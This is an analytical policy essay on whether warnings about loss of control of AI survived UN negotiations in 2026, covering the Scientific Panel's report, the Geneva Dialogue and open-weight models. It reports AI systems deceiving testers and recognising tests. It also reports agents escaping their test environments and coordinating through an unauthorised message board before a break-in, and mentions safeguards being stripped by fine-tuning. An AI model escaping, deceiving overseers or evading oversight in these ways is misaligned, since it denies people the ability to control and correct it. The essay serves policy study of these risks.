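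There was a case for excluding military AI from the Panel's mandate. The General Assembly deals with it in separate resolutions, and governments with advanced weapons programmes would probably have resisted a scientific panel that could examine them. But armed forces are among the users most likely to give AI systems dangerous powers, and a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many of these dual-use systems. The Panel can assess a general-purpose model, but not how an army uses it.

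The limit is explicit. Its effect on the loss-of-control warning is probably moderate, because most of the public evidence on deceptive or disobedient systems comes from civilian models, which the Panel can study. The limit has a greater effect on who attends, because diplomats who handle weapons and crises have little reason to follow a meeting about civilian AI and development. In September 2026, governments discussed loss of human control in the Security Council, whose mandate is peace and security.

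### Who staffs the talks?

ITU's head told the Geneva meeting that ITU and UNESCO had coordinated its joint secretariat. According to ITU, the other members were the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's executive office. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that governments had deleted the names of ITU, UNESCO and the digital office from the draft in June 2025. But governments also told the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources", and those three bodies already worked on AI.

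Staff who organise a meeting and handle its background papers can influence what delegates discuss. ITU's specialists know about networks and technical standards, and UNESCO's know about education, culture and ethics. Neither agency's job is to test frontier models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered the conclusions of the agency's own governance meeting as input to the Dialogue, which gave ITU a direct way to pass on its priorities.

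None of this proves that an official changed a line about loss of control, and the choice of the Panel's members is evidence against it. ITU, UNESCO and the digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The Secretary-General's final list of 40 included Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn about losing control of AI. If the agencies' outlook filtered out that concern, he would probably have been left off the list.

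In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), the anthropologist James Ferguson examined development projects in Lesotho, a country that depended heavily on wages its men earned in South African mines. Development agencies described it as an isolated farming economy that lacked roads, markets and skills, because a development project could supply these. For AI, his theory predicts something subtler than censorship, with UN agencies treating AI as a shortage of training and computers and avoiding the question of who holds power over it.

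*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the Geneva meeting. It objects to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and to putting opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. It also says that neither the Dialogue nor the Panel paid enough attention to which companies and governments cause the harms.

Ferguson's theory fits the remedies in UN texts better than it fits the G77's complaints, because the bloc has attacked technological monopolies and sanctions, which are openly political subjects. The theory also applies to experts who warn about misalignment, who can take the politics out of AI as easily as a development agency can. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson accused the Panel of turning corporate misconduct into a technical puzzle.

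### Documented harms and forecasts

Negotiators can defend a sentence about biased hiring software by pointing to cases. Severe loss of control has not happened, so they have to defend a sentence about it with experiments, near misses and argument.

Governments built a preference for existing evidence into the Panel's mandate. Under the February outline, the Panel could have started its own research on capacity gaps. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) then asked for a clear statement that the Panel "does not conduct new research" but collects and explains what others have found. The May draft referred only to "existing research", as the ICC had wanted, though others may have asked for the same thing. The ICC's proposed wording kept "capabilities", the word that governments dropped, and suggested that the Panel use information from AI safety institutes, so the ICC was not trying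 to keep the Panel away from advanced AI.

This limit still allows published forecasts, but it puts the Panel at a disadvantage with new systems because companies hold much of the evidence. A system may be out of date by the time the evidence about it is good enough for a cautious drafter. According to GDN Online, Bengio told reporters in July 2026 that AI capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

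An earlier change may have made it easier to warn about loss of control, even though the new wording looks weaker. In June 2024, governments replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding" in the Compact's aims for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). Scientists disagree about loss of control, so a panel that had to promote consensus would have had a reason to leave it out, much as UNESCO's experts once limited themselves to matters of "large international consensus".

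The main problem with this explanation is that governments accept optimistic forecasts. In 2024 they wrote in the Compact that AI has "immense potential" to speed up progress on all the Sustainable Development Goals, although few of those benefits had been demonstrated by then. Governments evidently demand stronger evidence for dangers than for benefits, probably because nobody objects to an optimistic sentence. The preference for documented harms therefore looks partly like another effect of drafting by consensus.

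### Words that opponents can share

The UN's editing guide acknowledges that delegates sometimes use "constructive ambiguity" to reach agreement on a sensitive text. It offers to help them keep "the desired level of vagueness" in all six official languages.

Resolution 79/325 gave both the G77 and the EU a text they could describe as their own. On the day governments adopted it, Iraq, speaking for the G77, stressed capacity-building and the inclusion of developing countries, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Denmark, speaking for the EU, praised the Panel's scientific independence and the involvement of groups other than governments. The Compact's phrase about "new risks for humanity" is useful in the same way, because a government worried about deepfakes and one worried about uncontrollable AI can both cite it.

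In a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, the sociologists of science Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that different groups can share without agreeing on what they mean. Trappers, amateur collectors and university biologists all dealt with the same animal specimens, for different reasons. A boundary object has to be flexible enough for each group to use and stable enough for all of them to recognise. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" has survived from one resolution to the next, as the theory predicts for a phrase that nobody defines tightly.

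The comparison does not extend to the work that people do with the object. The museum's director made collectors record where and when they had caught each animal, which gave the biologists the information they needed. Governments that promise trustworthy AI do not have to report anything comparable, such as a test result, so the phrase helps them agree without making them cooperate.

The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop held in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, where participants called for stricter rules that would require developers to make their systems controllable by design. They argued that transparency and accountability could not replace this requirement, although the resolution groups human oversight with both. They also said that controllability had once been a requirement but had since lost priority. No universal UN text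 on civilian AI had ever required it in those terms, so they may have had other standards in mind.

Good evidence suggests both that broad wording helps governments reach agreement and that the agreement may not last. The United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but six months later it called for a vote on the Panel's members. According to the UN, the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions.

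### Testing the consensus explanation

If the need for consensus keeps loss of control out of UN texts, then texts written by experts or small groups of governments should mention it more often than texts agreed by all 193 UN members. Three findings would count against this explanation: a text agreed by all members that mentions loss of control, expert or small-group texts that omit it just as often, or deletions made before governments negotiate.

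The comparison needs a definition that excludes general phrases about oversight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of national rules, uses a suitable one. It covers systems that people cannot correct or stop, that resist or circumvent human oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. The table applies this definition to the main texts on civilian AI and counts a text if it names the danger, even if it contains no rule against it.

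| Type of text | Names loss of control or a specific form of it | Does not name it, or covers it only broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated by nearly all states | None | UNESCO's recommendation; resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325; the Compact |
| Negotiated by smaller groups | Bletchley Declaration; Seoul ministerial statement of 2024; G7 code of conduct | OECD principles; ASEAN guides; Santiago and Montevideo declarations; the DCO's Riyadh call; Paris summit statement of 2025 |
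| Written by experts | UNDRR's study; the Advisory Body's final report; *International AI Safety Report*; the 2025 report on AGI; the Scientific Panel's report | UNESCO's draft of September 2020; the OECD futures group's paper, which lists possible causes |

The expert texts support the explanation. Experts can also publish their disagreements, whereas negotiators cannot write "some governments believe" in a resolution. The foreword to the 2024 interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, published by the UK government, describes an effort to handle disputes among experts "with intellectual honesty". But the expert texts are not independent of one another. Bengio helped lead two and sat on the panel behind a third, so part of the pattern may reflect who was invited to write.

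The number of governments involved does not seem to fully explain whether a text names the danger. The DCO and ASEAN have far fewer members than the UN, yet of their texts only ASEAN's expanded guide comes close to the subject, with its call for alignment research. The three texts that do name the danger came from the G7 and from summits about advanced AI, so the subject of a meeting seems to matter at least as much as the number of governments in it. The first two summit declarations, from Bletchley and Seoul, had fewer than 30 signatory countries each. The 2025 Paris statement had about 60 and no longer included the specific language on control. But France had also changed the theme of the meeting to inclusion and sustainability, so the effect of numbers cannot be separated from the effect of the topic.

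The work of Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, helps explain the regional differences. In a 2004 article on ASEAN, he argued that regional leaders rarely accept or reject an outside idea whole. They keep the parts that fit their existing practices and strengthen their own position, a process he called localisation. ASEAN's governments took up the idea of cooperative security, which suited their habit of consulting one another, and resisted proposals that would have let them interfere in each other's affairs. The same pattern appears in ASEAN's AI guides, which include safety testing and alignment research as voluntary matters for companies and national policy. Acharya also gave a large role to trusted local advocates, a role that fits Singapore. His theory is less useful for the DCO or the G77 because it describes how leaders adapt an idea they have already considered,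 and it explains little about a text whose drafters never took the idea up.

UNESCO's experts and the co-facilitators of 79/325 made deletions before negotiation, which also counts against a simple version of the explanation. They may have expected a refusal, but without records such as their private notes, that remains a plausible guess.

### Did drafters simply doubt the warning?

Another explanation, which does not depend on drafting, is that many governments may have thought loss of control was too speculative for an official text. This would have been a reasonable view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only "weak plausibility" for most components of the risk, and diplomats writing in 2021 or 2024 had less evidence. But the review also argues that governments cannot rely on probability estimates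 alone, and that the uncertainty justifies sustained research.

Doubt about the danger does not fully explain why governments left it out of some texts. The United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley that named it, then left it out of the resolutions they sponsored in the General Assembly the following year. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria signed at Bletchley too. For these governments, the setting explains the difference better than doubt does. There is no comparable evidence for the 100 or more developing countries that were not at Bletchley, and doubt may well be the better explanation for them. Even a signature is limited evidence of belief, since Nigeria's vice-president dismissed such fears as "paranoia" less than three years after the country signed.

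Doubt and the need for consensus can also combine to keep a sentence out of a UN text. A few sceptical governments can block it even if most others believe it, and they never have to explain why. The next opportunity to tell these two causes apart will be the second Dialogue, which Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* dates to May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs have to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, and for the first time governments will write such a text after their own scientific panel has warned them about control.

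## Did the UN scientific panel's 2026 warning survive discussion among governments?

The Scientific Panel's warning about control survived the experts' drafting and became public on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue's co-chairs did not include it among the four points of agreement they drew from the Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July. In September, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, speakers raised the warning again at the UN. Because the Panel's members and mandate stayed the same, these three months are a useful test of what happens to a warning as it passes from scientists to officials and then to governments.

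### Who wrote the warning, and on what evidence?

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. They first met in March 2026, then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Co-chair Ressa told reporters that the panel wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch.

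The Panel ran no experiments. Its report has nearly 400 references and represents a "broad consensus", so members did not have to endorse every point. This rule is looser than the silence procedure that governments use. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Most of a varied group therefore had to accept a sentence on control, but a lone sceptic probably could not have removed it.

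Nine UN officials served as rapporteurs, five of them from ITU and UNESCO. Those two agencies could have used this role to present the problem with AI mainly as a shortage of training and computers, if they had wanted to, but the executive summary still included the finding on control.

The evidence behind that finding is uneven. For particular behaviours, the Panel relied on published research, such as a 2024 survey of AI deception and a 2025 study of models that recognise when they are being tested. But the paragraph headed "Loss of control" has no references. Elsewhere, the Panel supported its statement that methods for retaining control "remain underdeveloped" with *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper by Nate Soares and colleagues that long predates today's agents. A sceptical government could fairly call this evidence thin. However, it is hard to cite a study for the absence of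 something, and anyone who rejects the finding should be able to name a method that works.

The wording on control methods also varies, from "underdeveloped" in the governance chapter to "lacking" in the executive summary, the part diplomats were most likely to read before Geneva.

### How much of the report is about control?

Passages on losing control of AI systems make up perhaps 4 to 6% of the report's main text, a rough estimate made without a word count. The share would be higher if it included everything on testing, which matters to both accounts of AI risk. Of the eight headings in the main evidence chapter, four cover the concentration of AI development, neglected languages, the AI divide and the conditions that make AI useful, and only one covers agents.

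| Part of the report | What the Panel wrote about control | What it discussed alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Reliable methods are lacking, and systems have broken safety instructions in laboratories | Misuse, unequal access and concentrated wealth |
| Measurement | AI systems can deceive testers and may recognise tests | Companies' control over safety testing |
| Agents | The risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy | Cyberattacks and faster scientific research |
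| Security | Loss of control is one of several alignment risks | Bias, electronic waste and the exposure of developing countries |
| Governance | Human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement | Fragmented rules and the digital divide |

The Panel came closest to the older argument about superintelligence in its section on agents, which gave a cautious version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. AI agents had outperformed human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours, though their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. Developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The Panel described this as a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up progress. The loop would also make loss of control more likely, because systems that "might eventually outsmart humans" would be harder to control.

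Bengio went further at the launch, saying some people at AI companies thought this kind of self-improvement could be as close as 18 months to two years away. He called himself "agnostic" on the timing but warned that it could happen and that "we're not ready".

The section on security lists bias, deception by AI systems, sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them) and loss of control together as alignment risks. The grouping makes technical sense because each involves a system's behaviour diverging from human goals or values. It also gives governments worried about discrimination or children's use of chatbots a reason to support alignment research. But developers can usually correct a biased system once they notice the bias, whereas loss of control means that correction no longer works. The Panel named loss of control, so this is pairing, but a reader could easily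 take it for a defect like the others.

The Panel's remarks on human oversight bear most directly on earlier UN texts. Governments had called for "robust human oversight" in both the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325, but the Panel found that nobody had yet turned this into a requirement with clear expectations about when people should step in, whether they can reverse a system's actions, and who is accountable. It added that putting a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve results.

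The report also gives a good reason to treat the two accounts together. Frontier AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. Many countries, rich and poor, lack the staff to check those results. The Panel suggested that national and regional AI safety institutes could help, and creating them would both build capacity and serve as a safety measure.

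Bengio also said at the launch that if AI progress levels off soon, other countries can catch up and power will be less concentrated, but if it continues at an exponential rate, the gap between "the haves and the have-nots" is likely to grow. The Panel associated faster progress with a greater risk of losing control, so a government that expects rapid progress has reason to worry about both that risk and the widening gap.

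### How did UN officials and the press present the report?

Ressa gave reporters three headlines: progress was not slowing, power was concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". Guterres, who spoke before her, drew "a single lesson", that without shared rules governments and people would have less say in the outcome. He mentioned the harm AI could cause, but not loss of control. He then left the briefing, saying that he respected the Panel's independence and that the co-chairs would explain the findings. He may therefore have left the subject of control to them, although he did choose which lesson to emphasise.

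The press release from the United Nations (2026) followed a similar pattern. Bengio said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm, and Ressa spoke of risks "to our species". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned instead that AI could widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems built "without them in mind". Guterres said only that the risks were real and that waiting was becoming more harmful. Of those quoted, only the scientists raised the possibility of catastrophe.

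News editors emphasised the risk of catastrophe. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, began with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. UN News also used the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the headline of *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), which appears on Global Issues. The photograph below the headline shows a doctor in Mozambique explaining how nuclear technology helps to treat cancer patients.

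Coverage became more general once the Dialogue began. On 6 July, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) still reported the Panel's warning that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities, and listed Guterres's four priorities for AI governance: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Three days later, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) described the report only as an assessment of AI's "opportunities, risks, and impacts". That phrase comes from resolution 79/325, so readers learned what governments had asked the Panel to study but not what it had found. Xinhua may have omitted the findings because the second article is short.

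A summary by ITU contains a less obvious change, in the meaning of "deception". ITU reported that Guterres saw the report's main lessons as the speed of AI development, the concentration of power, and the persuasiveness of "AI-enabled falsehoods and deception". The Panel had discussed such falsehoods at length, but it had also used "deception" for AI systems that mislead the people testing them. In ITU's summary, the word seems to refer only to people deceiving other people with AI.

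### What did the Geneva meeting carry over?

Governments had shown their priorities before the report came out. Bengio recalled that when he and Ressa briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, concentrated power and sovereignty. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in the written submissions for Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

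Delegates had time to discuss safety, as the session recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript lasted almost three hours. One of its two facilitators was UNDRR, the disaster-risk office that had published a study of existential risk and AI three years earlier.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduced. These areas don't quite match the four discussion themes that Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* listed before the meeting.

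| Theme in Geneva | Closest point of convergence |
|---|---|
| Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI holds promise for sustainable development, if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity |
| AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires sustained investment |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | None on safety, though a point on international cooperation mentions "interoperable approaches" |
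| Human rights and human oversight | Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the AI life cycle |

Safety was the only theme without its own point on the list. The safety session had also covered the compatibility of different countries' rules, and that topic is on the list. Loss of control could fit only under "risks" in the first point, which makes this a case of absorption. The list also omits human oversight, which governments had endorsed in two earlier texts.

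The Panel's work on development fared better. The co-chairs wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone", which closely resembles the Panel's heading on the AI divide. Uruguay had made much the same argument for the G77 in Geneva, so the phrase may have come from either source. The list "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical", also in the first point, predates the report because it comes from the name of the discussion theme.

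The co-chairs' four points of agreement do not cover everything that people said. Their full 18-page summary also covers the main discussions, and at least one Panel member, Balaraman Ravindran, raised loss of control in Geneva. The omission of loss of control from the four points shows only that the co-chairs did not see convergence on it.

The list does include one serious harm from AI. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij identified child protection as a prominent theme in the summary. The Panel had supplied alarming figures on this. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries had had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, and a British monitoring group had assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Delegates could agree on this danger because it already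 had victims, whom no government would argue against protecting. Governments evidently did not just replace safety with development, but a permanent loss of control has not happened and is not as easy to condemn.

De Mooij also noted that including every country makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". Finlay (2026) and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, who led the safety theme, gave a more practical explanation. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, they wrote that scientists and diplomats were working on "separate tracks" with no structured way to talk to one another. They wanted a formal channel from the Panel to the Dialogue before the next meeting in May 2027, and independent tests of new AI systems against agreed thresholds before release. These proposals are far more specific than anything in the four points, so the leaders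 of the safety discussion reached stronger conclusions than the meeting as a whole.

The separation was partly deliberate. Asked at the launch why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models, Bengio said that policy advice would politicise its work and "pollute" the evidence. He cited the political wrangling over Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summaries, which governments approve line by line. Keeping governments out of the drafting probably protected the sentence on control, but it also left them with no duty to respond to it. In Geneva, they could thank the Panel for its report and then agree on something else.

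### What changed by September?

The Panel had planned to follow its report with shorter briefs on urgent subjects, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance. Control was not among these examples, but the Panel devoted its September brief to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board before the break-in.

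This was much stronger evidence than the Panel had offered in July. The earlier report relied on laboratory tests and general reasoning about agents, while the brief was about an attack on a real company's systems. The incident fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but it gave governments an actual case of an AI system acting outside human direction.

Guterres changed his language as well. In Geneva in July, he had said that AI was advancing "at runaway speed". In September, days before the new session of the General Assembly opened, he applied "runaway" to the technology itself, naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". He was also now giving the warning of existential risk himself, whereas in his 2023 speech to the Security Council he had attributed it to AI's creators.

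The new wording is a clear case of pairing because it puts inequality, the central complaint of the development account, beside the danger from AI. It also uses "existential" loosely. Researchers who warn of existential risk from AI usually mean human extinction, and few people think inequality could cause that, though it does enormous harm. A government could accept Guterres's list without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival. It could still read "runaway AI" as a technology spreading too fast for regulators.

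In the General Assembly's annual debate later that month, 128 delegations, about two-thirds of the speakers, raised AI. This figure shows how widely AI was discussed but is a poor measure of concern about control, because a hopeful sentence about AI in schools counts as much as a call to stop AI development. The UN reported that "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent in the speeches but did not say how many speeches addressed each. "Control" is also ambiguous, since a leader may mean control over a machine or over a foreign company.

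In six of the non-Western positions that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, four governments concentrated on access or influence, while Nigeria and Argentina objected to fear or advance regulation. Six speeches are too few to estimate proportions, and the collection left out Western governments, some of which were calling for limits on frontier AI. But the speeches show that many leaders could talk about AI in 2026 without taking up the Panel's warning.

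### Did incidents or the Panel's authority make the difference?

The rise from five delegations in 2022 to 128 in 2026 is weak evidence for either explanation. The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most leaders would probably have mentioned AI by 2026 even without the Panel or the break-in. The shift within 2026 is more informative. In July the Panel had the attention of more than 60 ministers in Geneva, yet its finding on control did not reach the points of convergence. In late September the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The evidence had changed since July, while the Panel's authority had stayed almost the same.

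The Panel's behaviour supports this explanation, because misaligned agents were not among its planned subjects and it took them up after an incident. Ressa had identified part of the problem at the launch, saying that careful warnings based on evidence "are quiet by nature". The Panel had also described an "evidence dilemma", in which conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to act. Most governments seem to have waited for an event, as one would expect from that argument.

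Other things had changed besides the incidents. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora reported that in the week before 21 September, several chief executives of leading AI companies had publicly called for slower development, citing loss of control among other dangers. Governments had had two and a half months to read the report, compared with five days before Geneva. France held the presidency of the Security Council and chose to put frontier AI on the Council's agenda. The incidents strengthened France's case, but another country in that position might not have called the meeting.

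The Panel's authority probably mattered more for how governments could discuss the incidents. Without the brief, a delegate who wanted to cite the Hugging Face break-in would have had to rely on companies, journalists or a rival government. The brief provided an account from experts whom the General Assembly had appointed, including members from the United States and China. That was an advantage at the UN, where each side distrusts the other's evidence, though it did not persuade the American government to accept a larger UN role.

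The apparent recovery of the warning also depends on which texts are compared. A president or the Secretary-General can warn about AI in a speech without anyone else's consent, but a list of points of convergence has to reflect some agreement. A fairer comparison is between the Geneva list and what large groups of governments agreed in September. The BRICS declaration and the G77 ministers' largely unchanged opening suggest that the change there was small. The joint call for control of frontier models came from a smaller coalition that had chosen to work on that subject.

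The next co-chairs could give the Panel's findings a more direct role. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and for structuring the 2027 meeting. If the Panel's findings shaped the agenda, governments that disagreed with the warning about control would at least have to say so.

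## What is lost and what is gained when AI risk is described as a development problem?

The co-chairs in Geneva found agreement on capacity-building but not on loss of control. Capacity-building could still make AI safer, because a country that trains its own testers is more likely to notice a dangerous system. But a country could also reduce its dependence on foreign companies by downloading a powerful model that nobody can later withdraw. Development programmes can therefore lower or raise the risk of losing control, depending on what governments choose to share.

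### How do the two accounts differ?

| | Loss-of-control account | Development account | Loss from using only the development account | Gain from using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system's own behaviour | How people distribute and use AI | Fair distribution does not make a system controllable | Attention to bad translation, untrained staff and missing services |
| Party addressed | A few developers, the United States and China | Every government | No particular duty for those who could stop a dangerous project | A role for governments that oversee hospitals, schools and banks |
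| Timing | Before a system crosses a dangerous threshold | After researchers measure harm | Less chance of preventing permanent harm | Evidence about people whom AI is harming now |
| Scale | Global and irreversible | Local and uneven | Little weight for rare disasters | Attention to who is exposed and who can recover |
| Remedy | Restraint and testing | Access and investment | Few limits on what developers build or release | Means to adapt and check AI locally |

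The disagreement over cause matters most, because it determines what counts as a solution. Wider access solves the problem if the problem is that a few countries own the technology, but not if it is that a system deceives its testers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey made this point in *Access is Not Safety* about Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. European organisations wanted it to protect their own networks. In July 2026 testers saw alarming behaviour from the model, and the UK's AI Security Institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Full access would have given the European organisations no say in how Anthropic trained the model.

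However, much harm originates outside the model. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the screening saved patients' sight together with an existing network of clinics that provided follow-up treatment. Without the clinics, equally accurate software would still have diagnosed people, but they would have gone untreated, and testing the model alone would not have revealed this failure.

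A text addressed to every government also spreads responsibility thinly. Only a few companies can decide not to train a dangerous model, and only a few governments can make them stop. A resolution that asks all 193 UN members to build capacity gives those companies and governments no special duty. But the same companies and governments are poorly placed to prevent many everyday harms. The Panel gave the example of a scam in East Africa that uses AI, a local language and a mobile payment service. A regulator in Nairobi is more likely to recognise such a scam than a safety team in San Francisco.

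Waiting for measured harm before acting works reasonably well for a biased loan program, but it is a poor way to deal with a permanent loss of control, because of the "evidence dilemma" that the Panel described. Yet a government that restricts AI early over a danger that never appears may delay useful tools such as the Indian eye screening, and many of the people harmed by the delay will be poor. The two accounts now differ less on timing, because the break-in at Hugging Face gave governments a measured near miss to act on.

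The difference in scale is also less clear than it appears in the table. A runaway system could affect every country, but not equally. The Panel found that the global South is more exposed to AI security risks because it relies on foreign software and has less capacity to limit damage. If AI agents disabled hospital computers worldwide, Norway would probably restore its systems long before Malawi did. People who worry about catastrophe can therefore learn from the development account to consider which countries would recover.

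A recent appeal by The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, shows how easily a specific danger can drop out of a broad text. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* calls for a broader idea of AI safety that includes "social, political, and economic impact". Its signatories include Bengio, Ressa, Russell, Yi Zeng and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo. The three areas it treats as most urgent are peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. Loss of control is not among them, although three of the signatories are among the best-known people warning about it.

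The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) is just as broad. It calls for benefit-sharing and AI that supports sustainable development. It also says that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement in AI without the means to monitor and halt it, and it asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible. The signatories did not have to get 193 governments to agree, but they evidently saw no contradiction between the two sets of demands.

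### Open-weight models and computing power

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps them on its own servers can charge for access, monitor use and switch the model off. If the company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify the model. The table below summarises the Panel's comparison of four degrees of openness.

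| | Proprietary | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Nothing substantial | The final weights | The weights and some means of reproducing them, such as training data | The whole process |
| Outsiders' control over the model | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum, but currently insufficient | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

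Suppose a health ministry in a low-income country wants an AI assistant for rural clinics. If it uses a proprietary model, it must pay the company's price for as long as the clinics use it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, noted that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month worldwide in January 2025. That was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. The ministry would negotiate its own contract, but its budget per patient is also tiny.

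The company or its government can also end the service. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. The department lifted the order on 1 July. A small health ministry has little reason to expect its access to be more secure than NATO's.

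An open-weight model solves most of this problem. The ministry can keep patients' data in the country, adapt the model to local languages and keep using it whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. The Panel reported that developers in the global South have already adapted such models to predict crop yields and read medical images. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. *Openness in AI development*, by Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence.

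Suppose researchers discover, a month after the release, that the model deceives its users in some situations. The developer of a proprietary model can withdraw or correct it for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot find out who has the old one or make them install the new one. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, a process called fine-tuning. As Khawam (2026) put it in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control once they publish the weights.

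The ministry gains a model that nobody can take away, but the wider loss is that a criminal group can keep the model for the same reason. Better drafting or a larger budget cannot remove this conflict.

The size of the loss is harder to judge. The Panel's "almost none" refers to deliberate misuse, not loss of control. Open weights contribute to loss of control less directly. Somebody might remove a model's safeguards, connect it to the internet and leave it running on computers that its developer cannot reach. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents instead escaped from tests at the companies that had built them. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these escapes, and the Panel judged even proprietary developers' safeguards insufficient.

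Openness can also help researchers who study control. One way to check whether a model is being honest is to train a second program on the model's internal activity. As the Panel pointed out, outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access. A university can do it without asking if the weights are open. Open release therefore makes a dangerous tendency easier to find but much harder to correct in the copies people already have.

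The obvious compromise is to test models before release and publish the weights only of those that are not too dangerous. The health ministry would still have many models to choose from, because an assistant for clinics does not need to discover new ways of attacking computers. But there is no agreed threshold, and a model's size is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. The Panel cited evidence that people can tune small open models to be as persuasive as leading ones. Lopez Conte (2026) warned in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* that policy has not kept up with the spread of open models to malicious groups. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether governments could enforce a ban on open weights and how a ban would affect digital sovereignty.

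Computing power is easier to share without losing control of it. A cloud company can lend a university time on its machines, stop the service if something goes wrong, and check what kind of work customers are doing. Dennis and colleagues suggested such checks to stop anyone from using shared computers to train a high-risk model. They also discussed controls built into the chips, but these need much more research. Because the company can withdraw access, the university remains dependent on it.

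A national data centre gives a country more independence and less outside control. For most countries, this should not worry people who fear loss of control over AI, because these data centres have far less computing power than leading companies use to train their models. Dennis and colleagues cited an estimate that a leading company could spend as much as a billion dollars on computing for a single training run by 2027. A cluster for translation or weather forecasting costs far less. But moderate computing power is enough to fine-tune a powerful model that someone else has trained, so the risk depends on which model weights are available as well as how many chips a country has.

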